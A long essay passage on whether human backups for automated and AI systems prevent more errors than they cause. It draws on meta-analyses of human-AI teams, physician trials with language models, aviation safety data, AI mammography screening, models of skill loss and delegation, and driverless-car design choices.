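A second machine could check the first. If two machines each fail in 1 percent of cases and their failures are independent, both are wrong in only 0.01 percent. They disagree in about 2 percent, and someone or something still has to decide those cases, perhaps a person who now gets a steady supply of difficult ones. But if the second machine fails in half the cases where the first does, both are wrong in 0.5 percent, fifty times as many. Two copies of the same program would be worse still, just as flight 447's three speed probes gave little protection when they all flew through the same cloud. A separate supplier helps only if its product fails on different cases. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want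 From A.I* (2026) that customers who get both AI agents and the controls on them from one provider still need ways to test whether those controls work.

An organization could also have fewer people handle more takeovers each. In a comment on the Macroresilience essay, Steve Waldman asked whether one pilot responsible for fifty drones would intervene often enough to stay in practice. The essayist thought this might work if the drones alerted the pilot when they needed help, but not if the pilot had to monitor them all. It would keep r high on ordinary days, but only one person would be available when a shared fault affected all fifty drones.

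Finally, the person can judge each case before seeing the machine's decision, and the two judgements can then be combined. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's advice first, across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. Combining independent judgements was more accurate. It was also more accurate than giving people advice with explanations, except where people did no better than a coin flip. Judging every case unaided should help people stay in practice, but it leaves them doing much of the work that the machine was meant to save.

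## Does a human backup still prevent more errors than it causes?

When an AI system is better at a task than the people using it, giving those people the final say usually makes the results worse. The experiments that show this mostly used older AI systems and leave out much of what human backups do at work. Airline crews deal with a malfunction on about one flight in five, and almost none of those flights end in an accident. Hospitals have begun to remove some of the doctors who read medical images, mainly because the machines did well in trials and there are too few radiologists.

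### People who overrule a better machine

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small by convention.

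The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but when people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same setup for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent.

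Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, operators whose skills decay would lose the ability both to do the job and to judge when the machine is wrong. But the experiments compare different tasks, not the same people before and after they lost skill, so they don't test this.

The experiments also differ so much that their average result predicts little about any particular job. And their standard is slightly unfair to the combination, because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, while an employer has to choose in advance.

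Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Both figures also rely on AI agents, which searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that some of the loss comes from having both make the same decision.

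### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

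Nobody knows why the doctors with GPT-4 did not do better. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Sánchez points out that the trial did not test either explanation. The model alone also benefited from instructions that a researcher had refined and from case facts that clinicians had selected and summarized. Goh and colleagues warned against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

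*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another trial from that period, tested 92 physicians on open-ended questions about managing patients. Those with access to the same model, GPT-4, scored higher than those without it.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomized study from April 2026 in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for patients whose cases would normally go to a specialist for advice. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 (a much newer model than GPT-4), and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but with it they still scored below leading models working alone.

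The doctors often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the doctors knew things that the model had missed, but they lost more by ignoring its suggestions than they gained by adding their own.

The scoring probably exaggerates the doctors' weakness. It penalized omissions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not see a need to write down every piece of counselling or follow-up. Their automatic grader was also strict about anything a plan implied but did not state. A model that scores higher than a doctor is still not necessarily safe to use alone. Depending on the model, following its recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, mostly because the model left something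 out.

In their systematic review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using a model did not always do better than the model alone.

### Recovery and harm in 736 decisions

One recent study reports enough detail to calculate how often doctors corrected an AI system's errors and how often they replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the AI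 alone would have scored 87.5 percent.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI failed in 92 cases, and the doctors corrected 31 of them, a recovery rate of 34 percent. The doctors ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases the AI had got right, a harmful intervention rate of 10 percent. Giving the doctors the final say therefore raised the number of errors from 92 to 128. By the break-even formula, doctors with these rates would reduce errors only if the AI failed in more than about 24 percent of cases, but it failed in 12.5 percent.

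These doctors were not quite backups, though, because they answered before seeing the AI's answer. In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one. In all 31 rescues, they had already found the right answer and kept it. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first might spoil fewer cases, but might also rescue fewer.

Unaided, the doctors were right in 48 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong, but they gave up their correct answer in 17 of those 48, usually because they thought a source supported the AI. They gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw such support, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw none.

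The comparison also depends on how hard the questions are for the machine. This AI used Llama 4 Scout, an older model, and the questions came from existing collections that may have been in its training data. On open-ended questions based on newer case reports, the system was right 62 percent of the time with Llama 4 and 80.5 percent with GPT-5. If the doctors' two rates stayed the same, they would make the Llama version more accurate and the GPT-5 version less accurate. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates would probably change on harder questions.

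### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the information radiologists had when they assessed chest X-rays. Some assessments included an AI's predictions, and some included information about the patient that the AI did not have. The patient information made the radiologists more accurate on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

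The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which can lead them to reject it when it is right. They also treated it as independent of their own judgement, like the doctor in the earlier example who mistook the AI's reading of the same blood test for a second opinion. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

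Other experiments found that doctors trust AI too much. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. They also cite an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because the same person can overrule the machine when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one of these mistakes and worsen the other.

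Radiologists may still use a system differently after years of experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined real hospital use of an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists differed widely in how often they disagreed with it, and the disagreements persisted after years of use.

One reason to keep people involved is that they may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues note that full automation may not be best in that situation. A designer could give the AI the missing information, but only if someone has recorded it and knows that it matters. Trials that use written cases tend to leave out this human contribution, because the cases already contain everything relevant.

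Trials also usually leave out cases where the AI gives no answer. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a less skilled worker lowers output on ordinary days but is worth keeping trained because someone has to do the job when the AI fails. A trial in which the AI always works measures the lost output but not the benefit of having someone who can take over.

### The saves nobody counts

Aviation has some evidence about what people contribute outside trials. In 2013 PARC/CAST, a US working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which drew on accident and incident reports and on records from observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The group found that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were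 reluctant to intervene.

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used those observations to compare pilots' successes with their failures. Crews handled an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights. Airlines worldwide made roughly 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016, so crews would have handled malfunctions on nearly 49 million of them. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error contributed to 80 percent of these accidents, as people often claim, it contributed to about 310, or one for every 157,000 flights on which a crew handled a malfunction.

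The 49 million malfunctions in this ratio cannot all be counted as accidents that pilots prevented. Many were minor, and some would have been harmless even if nobody had acted. A better automatic system could also have handled some of them. Nobody has measured what share would have ended in an accident without pilots, but even if it were only one in 100,000, pilots would have prevented about 490 accidents, more than the 310 to which human error contributed.

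Accident records can't show whether a human backup prevents more errors than it causes, because they leave out the accidents that people prevented. Investigators find human error when a pilot causes an accident on a flight that the automation was handling well, and they often find it when the automation fails and the pilot does not recover, as on flight 447. When the pilot does recover, there may be nothing to investigate.

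This biases decisions about whether to remove operators. In the earlier invented example, a practised backup corrected 800 of 1,000 machine failures, missed 200 and introduced errors into 99 cases the machine had handled correctly. The accident file would contain 299 cases, each with an operator who either caused the error or failed to catch it. A manager who removed the operators to eliminate those 299 "human errors" would have 1,000 machine errors instead.

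A better backup can look even worse in such a file. If the operators caught 990 of the 1,000 failures but still spoiled 99 good cases, only 109 errors would remain, and the operators would have caused 91 percent of them, compared with 33 percent for the original backup. Anyone who judges operators by the share of accidents they cause will think the better operators are more dangerous, although far fewer accidents happen with them.

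The automation's saves go uncounted as well. Under normal law, an A330's computers keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft, and nobody investigates a stall that didn't happen. Counting only the pilots' saves would create the opposite bias. A fair comparison has to sample ordinary flights, as the cockpit observers did, and estimate what would have happened without the pilot's action or without the computer's. Experts can disagree about those estimates, but they can't make them from accident files, which don't identify the relevant flights.

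### Why hospitals remove a reader

The comparison is easier in medical imaging, because doctors can often find out later whether a patient had the disease. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so hospitals can test replacing one of them with an AI.

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. If any of the three flagged something, radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then work out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found.

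| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI was a good enough replacement for the second radiologist, but alone it would have found 15 fewer cancers than it did with one radiologist. An additional reader also flags more healthy women. Even in the AI-alone results, radiologists decided which women to call back, so the study did not test screening without doctors.

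The radiologist probably helped here because of how the hospital combined the readings. A flag from either reader led to a discussion, so neither the radiologist nor the AI could dismiss the other's finding alone. In the trials with language models, doctors could ignore a correct suggestion without anyone asking why.

The hospital made one radiologist plus AI its routine in 2023. The larger MASAI trial, also in Sweden, tested a different arrangement. An AI scored about 106,000 women's mammograms for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This approach found 29 percent more cancers than ordinary double reading and required 44 percent fewer readings. Final results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have suggested that the readers had missed more.

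The case for these changes was that the machine did well and breast radiologists were scarce, and it did not depend on showing that radiologists had become worse. In 2025, when the British government announced a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women, it also emphasized that one specialist might be able to do work that now takes two.

A shortage of staff can justify removing people who still improve the results. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) shows this with data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which covered 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. For each case, the method chooses the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI advice. When radiologists' time was assumed to have no cost, choosing case by case improved the result by 0.025 on a scale with a maximum of 1. As the assumed cost rose, the best choice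 became AI alone for every case, although the radiologists and the AI were as good as before.

Some systems go further and report results without a doctor reading the image. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It sends the rest to a radiologist. This is close to Agarwal and colleagues' advice to give each case to either the AI or a person.

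Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark in 2023. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 that specialists had judged abnormal, or 99.1 percent, whereas the hospitals' original reports had identified 72.3 percent. Radiologists may have seen some of the abnormalities missing from those reports, because they may leave out old or harmless ones that have nothing to do with why the patient came. The tool achieved its high detection rate by also flagging most of the normal X-rays. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8 percent of all the X-rays in the study, so radiologists would still have had to read most of the X-rays.

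The case for leaving the doctor out of eye screening was different. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which examines retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. The agency noted that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. For those patients, the alternative was often no examination, so a system that missed 13 percent of cases could still prevent blindness. For patients who already see an eye doctor every year, that miss rate would have to compare well with the doctor's.

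## Can skill loss and delegation feed each other until nobody is left?

In some mathematical models, skill loss and delegation can feed each other until the machine does all the work. A person who hands work to a machine loses skill, so the machine does better by comparison and the person hands over even more. This can continue until no work is left to hand over if people decide what to delegate only by who performs better today. But a firm that expects the machine to fail again has a reason to keep some skill, and in one model it gives the weakest workers the most practice. None of the models includes a decision to remove the operator, and nobody has fitted any of them to a real organization's decision.

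### When people delegate whatever the machine does better

The break-even formula for a human backup treats the operator's skill as fixed. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) let skill and delegation affect each other. They model a person who does many similar tasks and delegates a share of them, D, to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0, the level it drifts towards without practice, to 1, the best possible performance. The AI's skill, a, stays fixed. The loss on a task is the square of the distance from perfect skill, so a person with a skill of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.4², or 0.16.

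Change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − D)(1 − θ) − ΔDθ]

Change in delegation = κD(1 − D) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − D)(1 − θ) stands for learning: people learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more when they have more room to improve. The term ΔDθ stands for forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks people delegate and with how much skill they have. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the second equation, the square brackets contain the person's loss minus the AI's, so delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the person does, at a speed set by κ. The factors outside the brackets keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

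A person can end up in one of two stable states, either full skill with no delegation (θ = 1, D = 0) or no skill with full delegation (θ = 0, D = 1). Which one they reach depends on where they start.

A line divides the starting points that lead to one end state from those that lead to the other. At Huang and Vishnoi's default values (a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3), it passes through the point θ = 0.5, D = 1/3. There, the person is as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate, and what they learn from doing two thirds of the tasks offsets what they forget by delegating the other third. But this balance is unstable, because someone who delegates slightly more than a third will start to lose skill, fall behind the AI and delegate more.

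The equations give these outcomes for someone who starts with a skill of 0.6:

| Share delegated at the start | AI's skill is 0.5 | AI's skill is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full skill, no delegation | No skill, full delegation |
| 40% | Full skill, no delegation | No skill, full delegation |
| 60% | No skill, full delegation | No skill, full delegation |

This person starts out better than the weaker AI, so they begin to delegate less. If they start by delegating 40 percent of the tasks, they lose some skill at first but cut back soon enough to recover it. If they start at 60 percent, they forget faster than they cut back. When their skill has dropped to 0.5, they still delegate more than half of the tasks. From then on, the AI does better than they do, and they delegate more and more.

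Full delegation can be the end state even if the AI is much worse than a practised person. With an AI skill of 0.5, the loss stays at 0.25 on every task, whereas someone who kept practising would eventually bring it close to zero. Yet once the person falls behind the AI, delegating more is always the better choice for the next task.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to full delegation. With an AI skill of 0.8, the dividing line passes through θ = 0.8, D = 1/9, and all three starting points in the table lead to full delegation. The person who began by delegating 20 percent ends up with a slightly worse result under the better AI, a loss of 0.04 per task instead of zero, though they may do better with it for a long time first.

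An early evaluation would not reveal the problem. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30 percent of tasks to the weaker AI has an average loss of 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI. Their own skill also rises for a while, but delegation rises faster, until they delegate everything.

### What the spiral depends on

The spiral requires people to adjust how much they delegate based on performance. If a rule fixes delegation at 20 percent, skill settles at about 0.67 with the default values, wherever it started. At 50 percent, it settles at 0.33. People end up less skilled than with full practice, but their skill stops declining.

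In practice, people don't reliably delegate to whoever performs better. The radiologists who saw an AI's predictions for chest X-rays gave them too little weight, and other doctors have followed an AI when it was wrong. Huang and Vishnoi allow for such mistakes in a variant of their model. In that variant, people are more likely to end up delegating everything if they overestimate the AI, and less likely if they underestimate it.

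The paper also considers people who learn by studying the AI's work. If this learning is as strong as the forgetting, someone who delegates everything ends up with half the AI's skill instead of none. This is probably the more realistic result for a reviewer who reads the AI's output.

I find it harder to accept the main model's assumption that anyone who practises enough eventually reaches perfect skill and so outperforms any imperfect AI. This assumption is why full delegation always looks like a loss in the long run. In a job where even the best people make more errors than the machine, full delegation could be the better result. An organization cannot use the model to find out which kind of job it has.

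Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations but make stronger claims. In their simulations, human capability collapses abruptly once the AI's capability passes about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. Their skill equation, which has only three parameters, closely fitted 102 mathematics scores from the OECD's PISA school tests in 15 countries.

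Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation and entered it into the equation, so the fit does not test whether losing skill makes people delegate more, which is the half of the loop that matters here. The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations in which they also assumed how many tasks the AI can do and how strongly people copy each other. For medicine and aviation, they set the rate of forgetting to match a single result in each field, which any such model could do. They treated the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate as lost skill, although it may have had other causes. They also assumed that the pilots who failed a simulator task had once mastered it.

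Their claim that the collapse is practically irreversible follows from their assumption that someone with almost no capability learns extremely slowly, even after the AI is gone. Huang and Vishnoi's first equation has a similar feature, because the factor θ is close to zero when skill is. Yet former experts usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The assumption suits newcomers somewhat better, although beginners in many jobs improve quickly. An organization that has lost its teachers may still recover very slowly, but neither pair of equations includes the loss of teachers.

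### A firm that plans for the next failure

In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm chooses how much of the work goes through a worker over two periods. The AI is unavailable with probability π, and the worker must then do the task alone. These failures are always obvious, so nobody has to catch a wrong answer that looks right.

Let α be the share of tasks that the AI completes correctly when it works, s the share that the worker completes alone, and h the human share of the work, from 0 to 1.

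Expected output per task = (1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

Change in skill = (1 − π)(α − s)[h(φπ + γ) − γ]

The number δ sets how far the worker's involvement pulls the result towards their own level. If the worker is worse than the AI, involving them lowers output now. It also builds the skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. In the second equation, φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. Skill stays constant when the last bracket is zero, which gives the human share needed to maintain it:

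h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Suppose γ/φ is 0.1. Dividing the top and bottom by φ gives h = 0.1/(π + 0.1). If the AI fails 10 percent of the time, the worker must be involved in 50 percent of the work to keep their skill. If it fails 1 percent of the time, they must be involved in 91 percent. A more reliable AI gives people fewer occasions to practise the task without it, so they need to be involved in more of the remaining work.

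In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) used this formula to estimate a required share of 92 percent for radiology, if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 75 percent for software development, if it fails 30 percent of the time. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, took his parameters from published studies, including the disputed Polish one. Those parameters do not measure how radiologists or programmers at any firm gain and lose skill.

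The formula also depends heavily on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that learning requires both a working AI to learn from and failures that give the worker practice, but they also test other assumptions. If people learn only from cases in which the AI works, the required share becomes γ/(φ + γ), which is 9 percent in the example whether the AI fails often or almost never. A reviewer who works through each correct answer before approving it may be closer to this case, but one who just clicks "approve" learns little either way.

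The firm in this model may let skill decline. It sets a target level for the next period by weighing the value of a more capable fallback against the output it gives up now and the higher wage it will pay later. That value is proportional to how often the firm expects the AI to fail. At the values Singh and colleagues use for illustration, the firm aims for a skill of about 0.25 if it expects a failure rate of 35 percent in the second period, about 0.08 if it expects 30 percent, and zero if it expects 10 percent or less. As the AI becomes more reliable, preserving skill takes more human involvement, and the firm has less reason to preserve it.

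That is a reason to neglect workers, but it does not produce Huang and Vishnoi's spiral, because this firm involves workers more when their skill is lower. The least-skilled workers have the most to learn and earn lower wages, so they are the cheapest to bring up to the target. A person who compares today's results responds to lost skill by delegating more, whereas a firm that looks ahead may delegate less. The spiral depends more on which response is more common in real organizations than on the exact speed of forgetting, and neither paper has data on this.

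Workers can also resist losing their skills. When workers in Singh and colleagues' model can move between employers, they prefer jobs that build skill, because skill raises their future wages. A firm that leaves everything to the AI may lose workers to one that does not, so firms have a reason to involve their more skilled workers. But a firm that expects those workers to leave may also invest less in them.

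Singh and colleagues assume in their model that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill whatever they do. The model therefore leaves out skill loss among Bainbridge's former experts, who could once run the plant better than its controller.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan show that skill can drop a long way even if managers foresee the loss and pay for all the harm it causes. In their model, an organization must find errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organization chooses how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to buy, so as to minimize the total cost of practice, training and missed errors.

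People and the checker each add evidence about whether something is wrong. If K is the amount added by trained people and C the amount added by the checker, then at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

Detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. The 0.25 is the evidence untrained people would have anyway. When the checker fails, C is zero.

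Each extra piece of evidence helps less when there is already plenty. With the weakest checker in the example (C = 2.25), adding the first unit of human skill raises detection from about 47 to 59 percent. With the strongest (C = 16), the same unit raises it from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. An organization with a better checker therefore buys less human skill. In the table, each organization has gone a long time without interruptions before its checker fails.

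| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would detect 12.6 percent. With the strongest checker, the people held in reserve do only slightly better than that on the day they are needed. Their performance recovers because the organization immediately resumes training and practice, but in reality someone would first have to notice that the checker had failed.

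The managers have not made a mistake by their own standard. When both organizations start with the same skill, expected cost per period falls from 1.835 with the weakest checker to 0.701 with the strongest. Over a long run that includes the interruptions, the organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. If missed errors do the same harm whenever they occur, the organization with the strongest checker has chosen well. But averaging obscures the danger if one bad week can destroy the organization or kill many people.

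Error detection gets worse if others bear some of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. An organization that bears less than about 3.4 percent never invests in skill. In this model, then, an organization gives up human skill completely only if the checker is very good or if it bears very little of the harm from its own errors. Even with the strongest checker in the example, the organization keeps a little training.

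Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them. Their result also requires the checker to be a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, for instance by giving warnings that take skill to interpret, and a better checker of that kind could be a reason to train people more. The model has no loop, because skill does not affect how good the checker is or how much it does. Skill drops to a new level and stays near it while the checker works.

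### Who pays for the lost skill?

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much AI to use by weighing a worker's output now against the erosion of their skill. Part of the AI's benefit is independent of the worker's expertise, and part grows with it. Even a decision-maker who foresees the erosion may rationally accept it.

They call it a trap when the worker would have been better off over a lifetime without AI. It arises if the decision-maker plans over a shorter period than the worker, or if the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker outside the firm. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to protect a skill that takes ten years to disappear. The trap can't be detected from output figures, because AI raises output in the short run whether or not the worker is heading for a trap.

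*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from workers to organizations. The manager sees savings on wages, but the organization pays later, over a period that depends on how long its senior careers last. In every version of the calculation without apprenticeships, the savings are worth more than ten times the measurable later cost at the manager's discount rate. The comparison leaves out costs that nobody records, so the manager can calculate correctly and still damage the organization.

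The cost of keeping people vigilant is also a problem, as Wharton described in its account of Bastani and Cachon's work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting any effort out of them grows without limit as the AI improves.

Much of this cost comes from the payment rule. An employer who rewards accuracy pays on nearly every case, because the AI is usually right anyway. Rewarding each error caught means paying much less often, but it gives reviewers a reason to report errors that aren't there, so someone has to verify their reports. According to Singh and colleagues, Bastani and Cachon also find that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because people are easier to keep vigilant with it, so their result does not lead directly to removing people either.

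More help from a machine does not always reduce performance in these models. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) sets out conditions under which long-run productivity falls as AI assistance increases. In its version with an unreliable AI, whether productivity falls or keeps rising depends on the assumed shape of the function that relates effort and assistance to output. Researchers can choose that shape for mathematical convenience, so an employer would have to measure it to know which result applies.

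### If the firm could let the worker go

All these results concern how much people practise, how hard they check or how much they delegate. The person Huang and Vishnoi describe remains after delegating every task, and the organization Gan and Gan describe still has people it can retrain when the checker fails. Singh and colleagues assume that every worker brings in more than their wage, and they say their model concerns how much to engage the worker, "not whether to employ one".

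Suppose a firm with that choice earns $100 for each completed task and has 1,000 tasks a month. The AI fails on 5 percent of them, and a worker who costs $3,000 a month completes 80 percent of those 50 tasks. That brings in $4,000, so the worker is worth keeping.

If the worker's skill decays until they complete only half of the failed tasks, they bring in $2,500 and the firm saves money by letting them go. The firm would also save money by letting them go if they kept their skill but the AI's failure rate fell to 3 percent, because they would then bring in $2,400. The firm's accounts would look much the same in both cases. But if $500 of training a month would preserve the worker's original skill, the firm in the first case should pay for it, because the worker would still bring in $500 more than they cost. Training cannot help in the second case, because the worker has lost no skill.

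A spiral makes the first case easier to mistake for the second. As the worker practises less, the firm sees the AI's lead over them grow each year and may credit the AI for all of it. The spiral makes the worker look useless, but whether the firm then removes them depends on wages, on what happens to the tasks the AI cannot do, and on whether anyone requires a person to be there.

Measuring people and the AI separately would help to tell the two cases apart. Huang and Vishnoi propose giving people randomly chosen tasks to do unaided, scoring the AI alone on the same kind of task, and recording how much people delegate over time. They predict that people who start on opposite sides of the dividing line will diverge. So far they have tried the method only on made-up data. An employer who took these measurements before cutting a job would at least know whether the AI's score had gone up or the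 operator's had gone down.

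## Why did developers of driverless cars give up on the driver as backup?

Google, Ford and Volvo gave up on the driver as backup because they doubted that drivers would stay attentive enough to take back control in time. All three announced that they would build cars that need no driver, so their decisions are an unusually direct test of whether a poor human backup leads to full automation. Only Google's project has put such cars into regular service. Ford now plans to sell cars that hand control back to the driver, and other carmakers have returned to systems that the driver must watch constantly.

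### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road all the time and correct mistakes |
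| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 2 and 3 both keep a human backup, but a Level 2 driver has to notice when something is wrong, while a Level 3 driver can look away from the road until the car detects a problem and sounds an alarm. SAE's definition of Level 3 assumes that "the human driver will respond appropriately to a request to intervene", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). The car must also recognize every situation it cannot handle, because the driver may not be watching.

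### What Google saw in its own cars

By the autumn of 2012, Google's software could drive on freeways well enough for the project team to let other employees try it. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from the Google project that later became Waymo, describes the trial. Volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged by hand and then switched on the system for that part of their commute. Google told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew a camera was recording them.

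The volunteers loved it. One woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they did not keep their promise. One man turned around while the car was going 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works".

In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters that the company had stopped developing features that relied on drivers to take over in dangerous situations. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that test users had napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. CleanTechnica (2017) quotes Krafcik as saying that the decision came a couple of days after the nap. But Krafcik joined only in 2015, and the company's account from that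 year mentions no one asleep and describes a more gradual decision, in which the team first looked for ways to keep drivers engaged. It also doesn't say how many volunteers misbehaved. In both accounts, drivers stopped paying attention, and Google stopped relying on them as backup for that reason.

Astro Teller, who ran Google's laboratory for experimental projects, said "The cars performed flawlessly. The people did not." He added that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer" (reprinted from the Wall Street Journal in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*).

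Google had tested Level 2 automation, since its volunteers were supposed to watch the road. It did not test whether drivers who are allowed to look away can take over when an alarm sounds. For evidence on that, Waymo relied on takeover times measured by other researchers. Waymo's other reason, unrelated to bad backups, was that a car that needs no driver can carry people who cannot drive.

### Driver first, machine later

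Teller said that in 2012 the team thought it had finished. Its car could drive itself safely on highways, and a company willing to rely on the driver as backup might have started selling the system. Google instead had to redesign it to drive the whole trip without help.

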